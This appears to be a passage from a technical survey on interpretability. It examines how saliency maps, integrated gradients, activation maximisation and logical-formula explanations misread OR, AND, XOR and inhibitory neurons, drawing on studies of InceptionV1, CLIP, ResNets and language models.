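Calculations on two features reveal little about how attribution methods behave on trained networks. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, tested the methods on networks trained to compute known logical formulas. Each formula had an AND gate, an OR gate and an XOR gate, and a final gate of one of these three types combined their outputs. The input also included a few values that did not affect the answer.

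They trained small convolutional networks and small transformers on nine such datasets, the smallest of which had 256 possible inputs. For the main analysis, they kept the 233 networks whose output was correct on every test input. They then applied 12 methods, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and an estimate of Shapley values.

An irrelevant value should never score higher than one that the answer requires. Schwenke and Atzmueller counted the inputs for which this happened. It happened with every method on some inputs, and the rate varied with the final gate and with whether the correct answer was true or false.

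A second test hid the low-scoring values and trained new networks on what remained. The new networks often did better than the visible values should have allowed, so the pattern of hidden values must have carried information about the answer. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley estimate rarely leaked information this way on the simpler datasets. Every method leaked it consistently on the hardest dataset, which had an XOR as its final gate and four possible values per input.

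These results are a reason for caution about scores for whole networks, but they apply only loosely to an OR neuron. Schwenke and Atzmueller did not examine single neurons or an OR on its own, and they list experiments on single operations as future work. A needed value is also tricky to define for OR, because when both features are present, either one is sufficient.

Some of the apparent errors may also reflect what the networks actually do between the training points. Training constrained their answers only at the discrete values in the dataset. Integrated gradients also use points between those values, where a network may respond to an "irrelevant" value and still answer every example in the dataset correctly.

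### What a list of scores cannot contain

The equal halves are a tie between particular functions. Two theorems establish broader limits, each under its own assumptions.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that, for functions made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks, no saliency map in general satisfies both weak dependence and completeness. Weak dependence means that the scores depend only on which linear piece contains the input. Completeness, in the general form used here, means that the input, the baseline and the scores for both are enough to determine the change in output.

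The proof is by counting. A linear function of n features has n weights and a constant, but a saliency map has only n numbers. Some two pieces with different weights or constants must therefore share a map, and nobody can recover both outputs from it. The argument fails if the network has no constants (biases), or if the input and the baseline lie on the same piece.

The unit min(1, x1 + x2) shows the conflict. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0.5) both lie on its flat piece, where the activation is 1. The gradient is (0, 0) everywhere on that piece, so it is the same for both inputs but accounts for none of the activation. Integrated gradients account for all of it, but differ between the two inputs, giving (1/2, 1/2) at the first and (2/3, 1/3) at the second.

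Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to give scores to the biases too. When both features are present in 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the output's bias receives the whole activation and the features receive nothing. These scores describe the active parts of the network exactly, but they leave out the wheel and the window.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a feature's score reveals what happens when that feature changes. Its theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, satisfy both conditions.

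The theorem also assumes that features vary continuously and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. It further assumes that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can do. Under these assumptions, a test based only on the scores cannot be guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

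An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare the functions x and min(1, 2x). Both rise from 0 to 1, so completeness gives both a score of 1, although near the input x is still rising and min(1, 2x) is flat. A function that rises from 0 to 1.2 and then falls to 1 at the input would also score 1, even though it is decreasing there. Completeness ties the score to the distant baseline, but the question is how the function behaves near the input.

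OR and AND show this with two features. Suppose the wheel fades from 1 to 0.1 while the window stays at 1. The OR neuron, min(1, x1 + x2), stays at 1, and the AND neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), falls to 0.1, even though the wheel's score was 1/2 for both. The plain gradient is the better guide for sufficiently small changes, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is reliable for them.

The theorem limits what users can infer from the scores. Integrated gradients meet both of its requirements, so Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they summarise it as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

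Because a guarantee for every possible model may be too much to ask, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. They used each attribution method to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. The gradient and two other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image result is weak evidence here, because each feature was a single pixel and a wheel covers many pixels.

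They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises their theorem for offering no way to improve attributions, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. A single score of 1 for the wheel and window together would be correct for the OR neuron, but the AND neuron would get the same score.

### Attribution in 2026

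The central claim of Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey is that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They treat disagreements between methods as differences in those assumptions. They classify methods by five choices, such as the baseline, the path and the meaning of an absent feature, and ask researchers to report these choices.

The survey's running example is x1x2 at (1, 1), which is an AND neuron. With the baseline (0, 0), each feature scores 1/2, which the survey explains as an even split of the interaction. The features of an OR neuron would also score 1/2 each, but because each would score 1 alone and the negative interaction subtracts 1/2 from both. Stating the baseline, as the survey advises, would therefore not tell the reader whether the neuron computes AND or OR.

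Researchers who trace neurons in language models have started to replace integrated gradients for practical reasons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They considered integrated gradients slow and imprecise, so they used RelP, which takes one backward pass where their version of integrated gradients took ten.

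RelP replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same output for the given text, and then takes the gradient. Where the network multiplies two quantities, RelP halves the gradient so that the scores still sum to the output. Arora and colleagues used RelP to choose about 200 neurons, which accounted for nearly all of the model's behaviour on the task.

The halving rule again gives AND and OR the same attributions at (1, 1). For AND, written as x1x2, the gradient is 1 for each feature, and halving it gives 1/2. For OR, written as x1 + x2 − x1x2, each feature gets 1 from the sum and loses 1/2 through the product, leaving 1/2. In the two-layer ReLU version of OR, the natural equivalent of RelP would keep the ReLU switched off, so both features would again get zero attribution.

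Arora and colleagues checked the selected neurons by intervening on the model. When they kept those neurons and set the others to their average activations, the model still preferred the correct verb. When they set the selected neurons to their averages instead, the preference almost vanished. The second check is useful when causes are redundant, because a backup that the method had missed would have preserved the preference. But neither check shows how two selected neurons combine, because one keeps both and the other removes both, and OR and AND agree in those two cases.

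## Which other functions do these methods misread?

Like OR, the two-feature functions AND, XOR and "a wheel but no window" are each misread by at least one of the three methods, and a small calculation shows how.

### AND with both features absent

AND has a zero gradient when neither feature is present, just as OR does when both are. The sigmoid neuron σ(10x1 + 10x2 − 15), which closely approximates AND, has derivatives of about 0.000003 at (0, 0), the same as the sigmoid OR at (1, 1).

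The flat region also affects activation maximisation. Gradient ascent on x1x2 stays at (0, 0) if it starts there. ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is flat wherever x1 + x2 is less than 1, so gradient ascent on it doesn't move from (0.1, 0.1) either. A researcher can avoid this by maximising the weighted sum inside the ReLU, because the sum's gradient is never zero.

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) extended their earlier tests on known logical formulas to 14 attribution methods and 21 datasets. They grouped true ORs with false ANDs, because one present feature makes an OR true and one absent feature makes an AND false. Most methods did better on these cases than on those where the answer depends on every input, probably because a method could pass by picking out a single sufficient input. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which highlight image regions using a network's internal activations,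 tended to do worse on the true OR and false AND cases. All 14 methods struggled with XOR.

### XOR

For XOR = x1 + x2 − 2x1x2, the derivative with respect to the wheel is 1 − 2x2, which is +1 without a window and −1 with one. If half the images contain a window, the average derivative is 0, although adding or removing the wheel changes the output in every image. If only 1% contain a window, the average is 0.98, almost the same as the 0.99 for OR.

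Ignoring the signs prevents the cancellation but loses the direction of the effect. Every map then marks the wheel and the window equally, as it would for an AND neuron with both features present.

The cancellation occurs in the data as well as in the gradient. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) points out that if each feature is present with probability 1/2, the output of XOR is statistically independent of each feature alone, even though the two together determine it. On such data, XGBoost, a popular program that predicts with decision trees, gave one feature an importance score of 1 and the other a score of 0.

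For XOR, integrated gradients give an image with both features the same scores as an image with neither. Along the line from the baseline (0, 0), the wheel's derivative and the window's are both 1 − 2α, which averages 0. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee showed this in *Explaining Explanations* (2020) with a network that computes XOR. The same paper introduced integrated Hessians, which do separate the two images. For the polynomial with both features present, each feature scores 1/2 by itself and the pair scores −1. They also warn against taking second derivatives only at the input, because their network was saturated at all four inputs and those derivatives were zero.

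Scoring pairs is not enough for some functions of this type. For example, a neuron might fire when an odd number of three features is present, each with probability 1/2. Knowing whether any two of them are present still leaves the chance of firing at 1/2. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) proves that in this case all the pair terms are zero and the whole effect comes from the three features together.

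Activation maximisation gives a clearer result for XOR. From (0.6, 0.1), the wheel value rises and the window value falls until only the wheel is left. From (0.1, 0.1), both values rise to 0.5 and stop, with an activation of only 0.5, but any small difference between them grows by 20% per step until only one feature is left. The top examples are less useful because they show a wheel alone or a window alone, and the top examples of a strict OR show the same thing when features are rare.

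Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that XOR is unusual in pictures and text because the presence of one thing seldom rules out another: a photograph of a dog may also contain a cat. But when a classifier has to give each photograph a single label, it is useful to count some features as evidence against that label, and there is good evidence that networks do so.

### A wheel and no window

A neuron that fires for "a wheel and no window" computes x1(1 − x2), which equals ReLU(x1 − x2) when each feature is either fully present or absent. A wheel alone activates it most. In the earlier dataset of a million images, it fires for the 9,900 images with a wheel and no window, so its top examples never contain a window.

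If a neuron fires for a wheel unless there is also a window, its top-activating examples contain no windows, but a viewer would not notice their absence. A plain wheel detector would fire equally for all 10,000 images with a wheel, and a random 20 of those would usually include no window. The two neurons could have identical top examples, even though only the wheel detector fires for a wheel with a window.

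When the inputs are named features, the gradient shows that the window lowers the output. For a wheel alone, the derivatives of x1(1 − x2) are 1 for the wheel and −1 for the window. But a photograph of a wheel alone has no window pixels for a saliency map to mark. Integrated gradients give the window a score of 0, because its value is the same in the image and the baseline.

If a neuron computes "wheel AND NOT window", the interaction of the two features is −1, the same as for OR, because in both functions the wheel has an effect only when there is no window. A negative interaction therefore does not establish that each feature can activate the neuron on its own. Distinguishing the two functions also requires knowing how the neuron responds to a window alone, which activates an OR neuron but not this one.

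### Neurons activated by absent concepts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, studied such neurons systematically. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of a particular input, if adding the concept to that input lowers the activation:

f(input with the concept) < f(input without it)

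OR and AND are monotonic, so adding one of their features never lowers the neuron's activation. With XOR, adding a feature lowers the activation whenever the other feature is already present. For the "a wheel and no window" neuron, adding a window lowers the activation only when there is a wheel, because otherwise the activation is already zero.

Such a neuron needs a negative weight from a detector of the unwanted concept and some positive activation for that negative input to cancel. The positive activation can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer or the bias.

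Hesse and colleagues' first example comes from the fruit fly. Some of its visual neurons respond to rightward motion and are less active during leftward motion. This helps the fly distinguish sideways movement from an approaching predator, whose growing outline moves in several directions at once. The Hassenstein–Reichardt model explains this by subtracting the output of one motion detector from that of its mirror image.

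Hesse and colleagues built a small network on this principle and set its weights by hand. Its first layer compares two consecutive video frames and has one channel for each direction of motion. The first output subtracts leftward from rightward motion, with weights of 1 and −1. The second output averages the two, with weights of 0.5 each. For the first output, both integrated gradients and the most activating patch showed only rightward motion, not that leftward motion reduces the output.

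They propose two additions to standard practice. The first is to attribute a neuron's activation on inputs from other classes, which may contain the inhibiting concept. For x1(1 − x2) and an image with both features, integrated gradients give the wheel 1/2 and the window −1/2, which reveals the inhibition. The second is to look for the input that minimises the neuron's activation. Both worked on the motion detector, where leftward motion received a negative score and appeared in the least activating patch.

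The minimisation has to use the weighted sum before the activation function. For ReLU(x1 − x2), that sum is lowest, at −1, when the image contains only a window. After the ReLU, a window alone, a blank image and an image with both features all give 0.

A network can also learn this arrangement. Hesse and colleagues trained a two-layer network to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. One channel responded to red and blue and had a positive connection to the "no green pixel" output. Another responded to green and had a negative connection to the same output. The standard methods highlighted only the red and blue pixels.

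### Inserting patches into photographs

Hesse and colleagues tested large image-classification networks. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they found the 100 ImageNet photographs that activated it most. They covered a random corner of each photograph with a 48-by-48-pixel patch from another photograph. The table gives the mean activation over all channels.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
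|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The least activating patch lowered the mean activation by 68% in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50, while a random patch lowered it by about 10%. The figures for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, are not directly comparable, because the model represents an image as a set of vectors called tokens and Hesse and colleagues recorded the lowest activation among them. This is why even the starting value is negative.

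The least activating patches had a statistically significantly different effect on activation from random patches in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. When patches were instead based on an earlier method's logical descriptions that contained the operator NOT, they lowered the activation no more than random patches did.

These numbers are weaker evidence for "A and not B" than they may seem, because each activation for VGG19 and ResNet-50 is an average over all positions in the photograph and can be negative. The VGG19 mean fell to −0.38 with a larger patch of 64 by 64 pixels. A strongly negative response in one corner can lower the average even if the response to the dog in the middle stays the same. Applying a ReLU before averaging would remove this effect.

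Hesse and colleagues partly answered this by testing ResNet-50's predictions. They took photographs that the network classified correctly and pasted in the eight patches that least activated the most important channel. The predicted class changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. Many of these changes probably happened because the patches added evidence for other classes. When Hesse and colleagues prevented any activation from rising, the rates fell to 8.2% and 3.5%. Inhibition alone therefore changed some predictions, but far fewer than 84%.

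Using a feature's absence as evidence can also matter in practice. In another experiment, Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs in which every benign skin lesion came with a colourful patch and no malignant one did. When they penalised the network for using the patch as evidence of a benign lesion, it still treated the patch's absence as evidence of a malignant one. Its accuracy was 41% when the patches were on the malignant lesions instead. Penalising both uses of the patch raised accuracy to 59%.

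Hesse and colleagues acknowledge several limits:

- Nobody can add a concept to a photograph, or remove it, without changing something else, so their experiments only approximate the definition.
- A negative attribution may be noise and does not guarantee that a neuron encodes an absence.
- Attributing on many classes is expensive. In the skin-lesion experiment, it roughly doubled the cost of computation.
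- They tested only image classifiers and assumed that concepts correspond to single neurons.

They also hand-picked three of each channel's eight least activating patches for their illustrations. The full sets of eight show that some channels respond to the absence of several unrelated things.

### Can people interpret a minimised image?

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) had already raised two objections to minimised images in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*. One is that a ReLU discards negative values, so a strongly negative sum has the same effect on the network as a slightly negative one. This objection applies less to language models whose activation functions let some negative values through. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) found that cutting off the negative values of a few neurons in each layer made several families of language models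 considerably worse at predicting text.

The other objection is that people may not understand what they see. Hamblin and colleagues showed 48 participants six images that strongly activated a feature of Inception-V1 and asked them to pick another activating image and the most inhibiting one from a set of nine. Participants could find the activating image in all three layers tested. They were significantly better at finding the inhibiting image in the first layer than in the two later ones.

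Hamblin and colleagues prefer images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. For the neuron above, this could be an image with both a wheel and a window. Such an image shows the effect of the negative weight, which keeps the neuron from firing. In a small network trained on XOR, an image with both features activated a hidden OR unit, which excited the output, and a hidden AND unit, which cancelled that excitation. In the deeper layers of a real classifier, however, images of this kind excited and inhibited many features at once. Hamblin and colleagues suspect this happens because features share neurons, in which case the inhibition may reveal little about any one feature.

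### Do the two additions help with OR?

Minimising the weighted sum does not distinguish OR from AND. The sum is x1 + x2 for the graded OR and x1 + x2 − 1 for the AND neuron, and both are lowest when neither feature is present. In a real network, the minimised image might show a third feature that inhibits the neuron, but it would not show how the wheel and the window combine.

The values do differ, with the sum running from 0 to 2 for the graded OR and from −1 to 1 for AND. Someone who already knew that the wheel and the window contribute equally and additively could predict the response to one feature alone by taking the midpoint. Without that knowledge, the values are not enough to predict it, as the theorems by Geirhos and colleagues show for monotonic functions.

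The motion detector's second output is an example of this. It averages leftward and rightward motion, so it is a graded OR that responds at half strength to either direction alone. Hesse and colleagues considered the standard explanations of this output faithful because they showed both directions, but the same explanations would also show both directions for an AND. The least activating patch gave an activation of zero, which correctly indicated that nothing inhibits the output but did not show whether the output needs both directions.

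Applying attribution to images from other classes helps only if one of them happens to contain only a single feature. The neuron's activation on that image is then enough to tell the two functions apart, without any attribution.

The table below uses the polynomial version of each function. The top examples assume that wheels and windows are rare and independent.

| Function | Saliency map | Optimised input | Top-activating examples |
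|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Blank when both features are present | One feature or both, depending on the start | Usually one feature each; both together for a graded OR |
| AND | Blank when neither feature is present | Both features | Both features |
| XOR | Marks both features on every input, with signs that depend on the other feature | One feature alone | One feature each, as for a strict OR |
| Wheel and no window | For a wheel alone, marks the wheel but has no window pixels to mark | Wheel alone | Wheel alone, as for a plain wheel detector |

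## Do trained networks contain neurons that behave like an OR?

Trained networks contain many neurons that respond to any of several alternatives, such as a dog's head facing either left or right. It is harder to say whether any of these neurons is a strict OR, because researchers rarely report the activation when two alternatives are present together.

### What "responds to A or B" leaves open

The statement that a neuron "responds to A or B" covers only two of the four possible inputs.

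| Neuron | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Graded OR: ReLU(x1 + x2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.9) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| AND: ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The statement is true of every neuron in the table except the last. The graded OR differs from a plain sum of the features only when something else pushes the sum below zero. A more negative bias moves the neuron gradually towards AND. With a bias of −0.9, the neuron still fires for either feature alone, but it fires 11 times as strongly for both together. To tell these neurons apart, a researcher therefore needs to measure how strongly each one responds to A alone, to B alone and to both.

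### A dog's head facing either way

The best-known candidate is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to dogs' heads whichever way they face. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how the network builds it. Over three layers, one pathway detects left-facing heads and a mirrored pathway detects right-facing ones, and each inhibits the other through negative weights. Later units respond to both pathways. Olah and colleagues called this pattern "unioning over cases" and were surprised by it, because the network could simply have detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

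Their evidence consists of the weights, optimised images and photographs that activate the unit. They do not give its activations for a left-facing head, a right-facing head and both. They do remark that the mutual inhibition makes the circuit somewhat like an XOR, and a simplified version shows how much depends on the strength of that inhibition. Let l and r be 1 when a left-facing or right-facing head is present, and let k be the strength:

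activation = ReLU(l − kr) + ReLU(r − kl)

One head alone gives 1 whatever the value of k, and both together give 2(1 − k) for k between 0 and 1. The unit is a graded OR when k = 0, a strict OR when k = 0.5 and an XOR when k = 1. In the real network, some parts of heads also influence the later units directly, without going through the two pathways, so knowing k exactly would not be enough to classify the unit.

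With k = 0.5, the saliency map for this strict OR highlights both heads rather than being blank, because when both are present the activation has a derivative of 0.5 with respect to each. Fading either head to half strength lowers the activation from 1 to 0.75, but removing it completely leaves the activation at 1.

A single head cannot face both ways at once, so ordinary photographs hardly distinguish the three versions. An optimised input can combine the two orientations, and Olah and colleagues describe the geometry in this unit's visualisation as impossible but informative.

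InceptionV1 also contains a real wheel-and-window neuron, a car detector in a middle layer. It has positive weights from wheel detectors at the bottom of its field of view and from window detectors at the top. These weights don't determine whether a wheel alone is enough to activate it, because ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) have the same weights and differ only in their bias. Calling the neuron a car detector suggests that it needs more than one part, but Olah and colleagues do not report its response to a wheel alone.

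This work is more than six years old. Olah and colleagues planned to test the dog-head circuit by editing its weights. They called their evidence that features recur across networks anecdotal, and it covered low-level features such as curve detectors, not dogs' heads.

### A photograph, a drawing or a written name

The alternatives that activate an OR-like neuron can look nothing alike. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studies CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. One neuron in CLIP responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". A face neuron in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

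This comparison tested photographs, drawings and words separately, so it shows that each is enough to activate the neuron, but not how the neuron responds when two appear together. That would be easy to test, since many comic covers show both the hero and his name.

CLIP also provides some evidence that the rest of a network treats the alternatives that activate a neuron as interchangeable. OpenAI's summary of the work describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Activating the neuron with that string could make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. The string may have affected other neurons too, so the finance neuron may not account for the whole error.

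For a few neurons, Goh and colleagues looked beyond the strongest responses. They labelled more than 400 images that excited an East Africa neuron to different degrees. Flags, country names and other national symbols excited it most. Medium activations were much more common and mostly reflected the ethnicity of the people in the picture, which a list of top examples would have missed.

The neuron for Donald Trump responded to a similar range of subjects. More than 90% of the images that activated it by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, but it also responded more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence. Both neurons respond more strongly to some alternatives than to others, whereas a strict OR would respond equally to each.

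### Logical formulas fitted to activations

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used a program to search for logical descriptions of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. Each unit's mask was the set of pixels where its activation was in its top 0.5%. The images came with pixel-by-pixel labels for 1,105 concepts. The program combined these concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and looked for the formula that best matched the mask. It scored each formula by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels covered by both the formula and the mask divided by the number covered by at least one of them.

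The single concept that best matched unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that joined eight kinds of sports ground with OR, then excluded football fields and railings, reached 0.17. Averaged over all units, the IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, so even the longer formulas matched the activations only loosely.

OR appears often in these formulas. For example, "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "pool table OR arcade machine OR slot machine" each recurred for several units. Mu and Andreas sorted units by meaning and did not count operators. Of the 128 units they inspected, 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, and ten of those had the form "A AND NOT B". The other 40 responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

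The score itself makes OR easy to add. Suppose a formula and a unit's mask share I pixels and together cover U. Adding a concept with OR brings in c new pixels, of which h are in the mask. The IoU changes from I/U to

(I + h) / (U + c − h)

This raises the score whenever h/(c − h) is greater than I/U. If the IoU starts at 0.059, the unit's mask must cover more than about 5.6% of the new concept's pixels. That is 11 times the average of 0.5%, so a concept that meets this condition is related to the unit. But "A OR B" could still score higher than "A" alone even if the unit stays below its threshold on 94% of B.

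An OR in a unit's formula can also stand for a single feature that the concept vocabulary lacks. Mu and Andreas found a unit whose formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". They concluded that it detects vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) keeps the same kind of formula but uses a model to label the images and lets the user add concepts. With a label for vertical rails, that unit's formula might no longer contain an OR.

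The formulas also cannot distinguish a strict OR from a graded one. In the earlier dataset of a million images, the top 0.5% is 5,000 images. Whether the neuron is a strict or a graded OR, all 5,000 contain a wheel or a window. The full dataset has 19,900 such images, so "wheel OR window" has an IoU of 0.25.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, examined how much the formulas depend on the search. Mu and Andreas kept only the ten best formulas at each length and extended those, which can miss the best one overall. La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm is guaranteed to find the best formula of a given form. It found a different formula from the usual search for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. Where the two differed, the average IoU improved only from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in the DenseNet,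 so different formulas can fit a unit almost equally well.

Some formulas fit a unit equally well. For one unit, the usual search gave "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal algorithm gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". These differ only for a ball pit in a dining room, which never occurs in the dataset, so the dataset can't be used to check whether a dining room would stop the unit from responding to a ball pit, as the first formula implies. The same problem would arise with "wheel OR window" and "exactly one of wheel and window" if wheels and windows never appeared together.

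Mu and Andreas warned that their formulas cannot definitively establish causal chains, but they tested a few by editing images. One unit that contributed to the label "clean room" also detected ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the network's answer from "corridor" to "clean room", though the same edit did not work on the other networks they tried. The result supports the claim that an igloo is enough to activate the unit, but it doesn't show how the unit responds to an igloo in a clean room.

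### Neurons with unrelated triggers

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. InceptionV1 has one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Goh and colleagues considered whether the neuron might be detecting a single feature shared by cats' eyes and car lights. But the optimised images showed a whole cat's head with whiskers and, separately, the metal and corners of a car, so the researchers concluded that the neuron was "genuinely OR(cat, car)". They based this conclusion on feature visualisation, without testing how the neuron responds to a cat and a car together.

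Goh and colleagues classified 18% of a sample of 50 CLIP neurons as polysemantic, compared with 31% of the units that Mu and Andreas inspected in ResNet-18. The two groups used different networks and procedures, so the difference means little. Some CLIP neurons combined features with a superficial link, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues suggested that such a neuron might start from a similarity in spelling and then extend to each meaning separately, but they could not rule out coincidence.

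A neuron can respond to cars or dogs even if the network has no use for the category "car or dog". Olah and colleagues found that the layer after InceptionV1's car detector spreads the car signal over several neurons, many of which mainly detect dogs. They call this superposition, and suggest that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. For example, four neurons could represent six features if each feature activates a different pair of neurons.

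| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 fires for a car, a dog or a boat. But a neuron in the next layer can detect cars alone by computing ReLU(n1 + n2 − 1), where n1 and n2 are the activations of neurons 1 and 2. Other neurons can recover the other five features in the same way, so no neuron in the next layer has to respond to "car, dog or boat". This works when features appear one at a time, but a dog beside a tree activates both neurons 1 and 2 and so sets off the car detector.

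We still need the OR to predict the activation of neuron 1, since a description that mentions only cars won't predict its response to dogs. But this OR is not evidence that the network groups the three features together. The dog-head unit is different, because a signal that doesn't depend on which way the head faces is obviously useful to a network that classifies dog breeds.

The 2022 paper *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* studies a network's connections by removing all but the parts that reproduce one unit's activation on particular images. It shows how separate subcircuits combine to produce polysemantic features, which supports the idea that unrelated features reach a unit by different routes. It does not establish what the unit does when signals arrive by both routes at once.

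### Do sparse autoencoders remove the difficulty?

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of learned directions, using only a few at a time. If it worked perfectly on the four neurons above, it would find six directions, one for each feature, and the accidental ORs would disappear.

Each learned unit applies a nonlinear function, often a ReLU, to a weighted sum of activations, so it can respond to either of two alternatives. EleutherAI's feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" is an example.

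Arora and colleagues point to two known faults of learned units, splitting and absorption, which they say lead to polysemanticity. Splitting divides one concept among several units. It could replace the dog-head unit with one unit for left-facing heads and another for right-facing heads. These would be easier to describe but would hide that the network had joined the two views. In absorption, a specific unit takes over some of a general unit's cases. If another unit represents poodles, a unit for dogs might stop firing for them and so compute "dog and not poodle". Autoencoders also reconstruct the original activations imperfectly, and the remainder has no description.

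So sparse autoencoders may remove some ORs, but researchers still have to test how the learned units combine their features. Neurons also remain useful in current language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits as small as those made of autoencoder units. Circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs of the same layers. They also tested the instruction-tuned version of the model on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, rescaling the activation of one neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

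### Gated neurons

Many current language models, including Llama and OLMo, use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums instead of passing one sum through a nonlinear function:

activation = Swish(gate) × in

Here "gate" and "in" are the two sums, and Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. For negative z, Swish is slightly negative, with a minimum of about −0.28. A gated neuron's activation is therefore positive either when both sums are positive or when both are negative.

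Suppose feature A adds 2 to both sums and feature B subtracts 2 from both. The activation is 3.52 for A alone and 0.48 for B alone. When both are present, their contributions cancel and the activation is 0, so the neuron behaves like an unequal XOR. Its top examples would show only A, even though B also excites it.

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that shows text examples separately for each combination of signs of a neuron's two sums. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and examined a last-layer neuron whose output weights promote the word "again". Both sums were negative in 17% of cases, and the strongest of these activations often came just before a likely "again", for example on the word "once". These activations never exceeded 1.58. When both sums were positive, the activation reached 3.48, but the examples had no obvious pattern. A list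 of the strongest positive activations would have contained only examples where both sums were positive, and missed the ones linked to "again".

Both kinds of positive activation push the model's output in the same direction, because the neuron multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation. In that limited sense, the neuron acts like an OR of two alternatives. But Gerstner and Schütze could identify only one of the alternatives, and they present this neuron as an example of what the tool can reveal, not as a typical case.

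Gated neurons also escape the proof that a single ReLU neuron cannot compute a strict OR. With a ReLU as the gate, to keep the arithmetic simple, one neuron can compute

ReLU(x1 + x2) × (1.5 − 0.5(x1 + x2))

This gives 0 with neither feature, 1 × 1 = 1 with one, and 2 × 0.5 = 1 with both. Swish works too, with slightly different constants. With both features present, the derivative with respect to each is −0.5, so a saliency map would make both features appear to reduce the activation. The saturating ORs and the dog-head circuit with k = 0.5 have the same activations as this one on all four inputs, but with both features present, the saturating ORs have a gradient of zero and the dog-head circuit has a gradient of +0.5 for each feature. Whether training ever produces the gated version is unknown.

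### How common are strict ORs?

Nobody appears to have measured how common strict OR neurons are in trained networks. The main cases provide only part of the necessary evidence.

| Case | Each alternative alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Dog-head unit in InceptionV1 | Weights and example images, without activations | Not reported |
| Spider-Man neuron in CLIP | Example images of each kind | Not part of the comparison |
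| Formulas from Mu and Andreas | Whether each pixel is in the top 0.5% | The same, where the labels overlap |
| "Again" neuron in OLMo-7B | Strongest activations for each combination of signs | No pair of features to combine |

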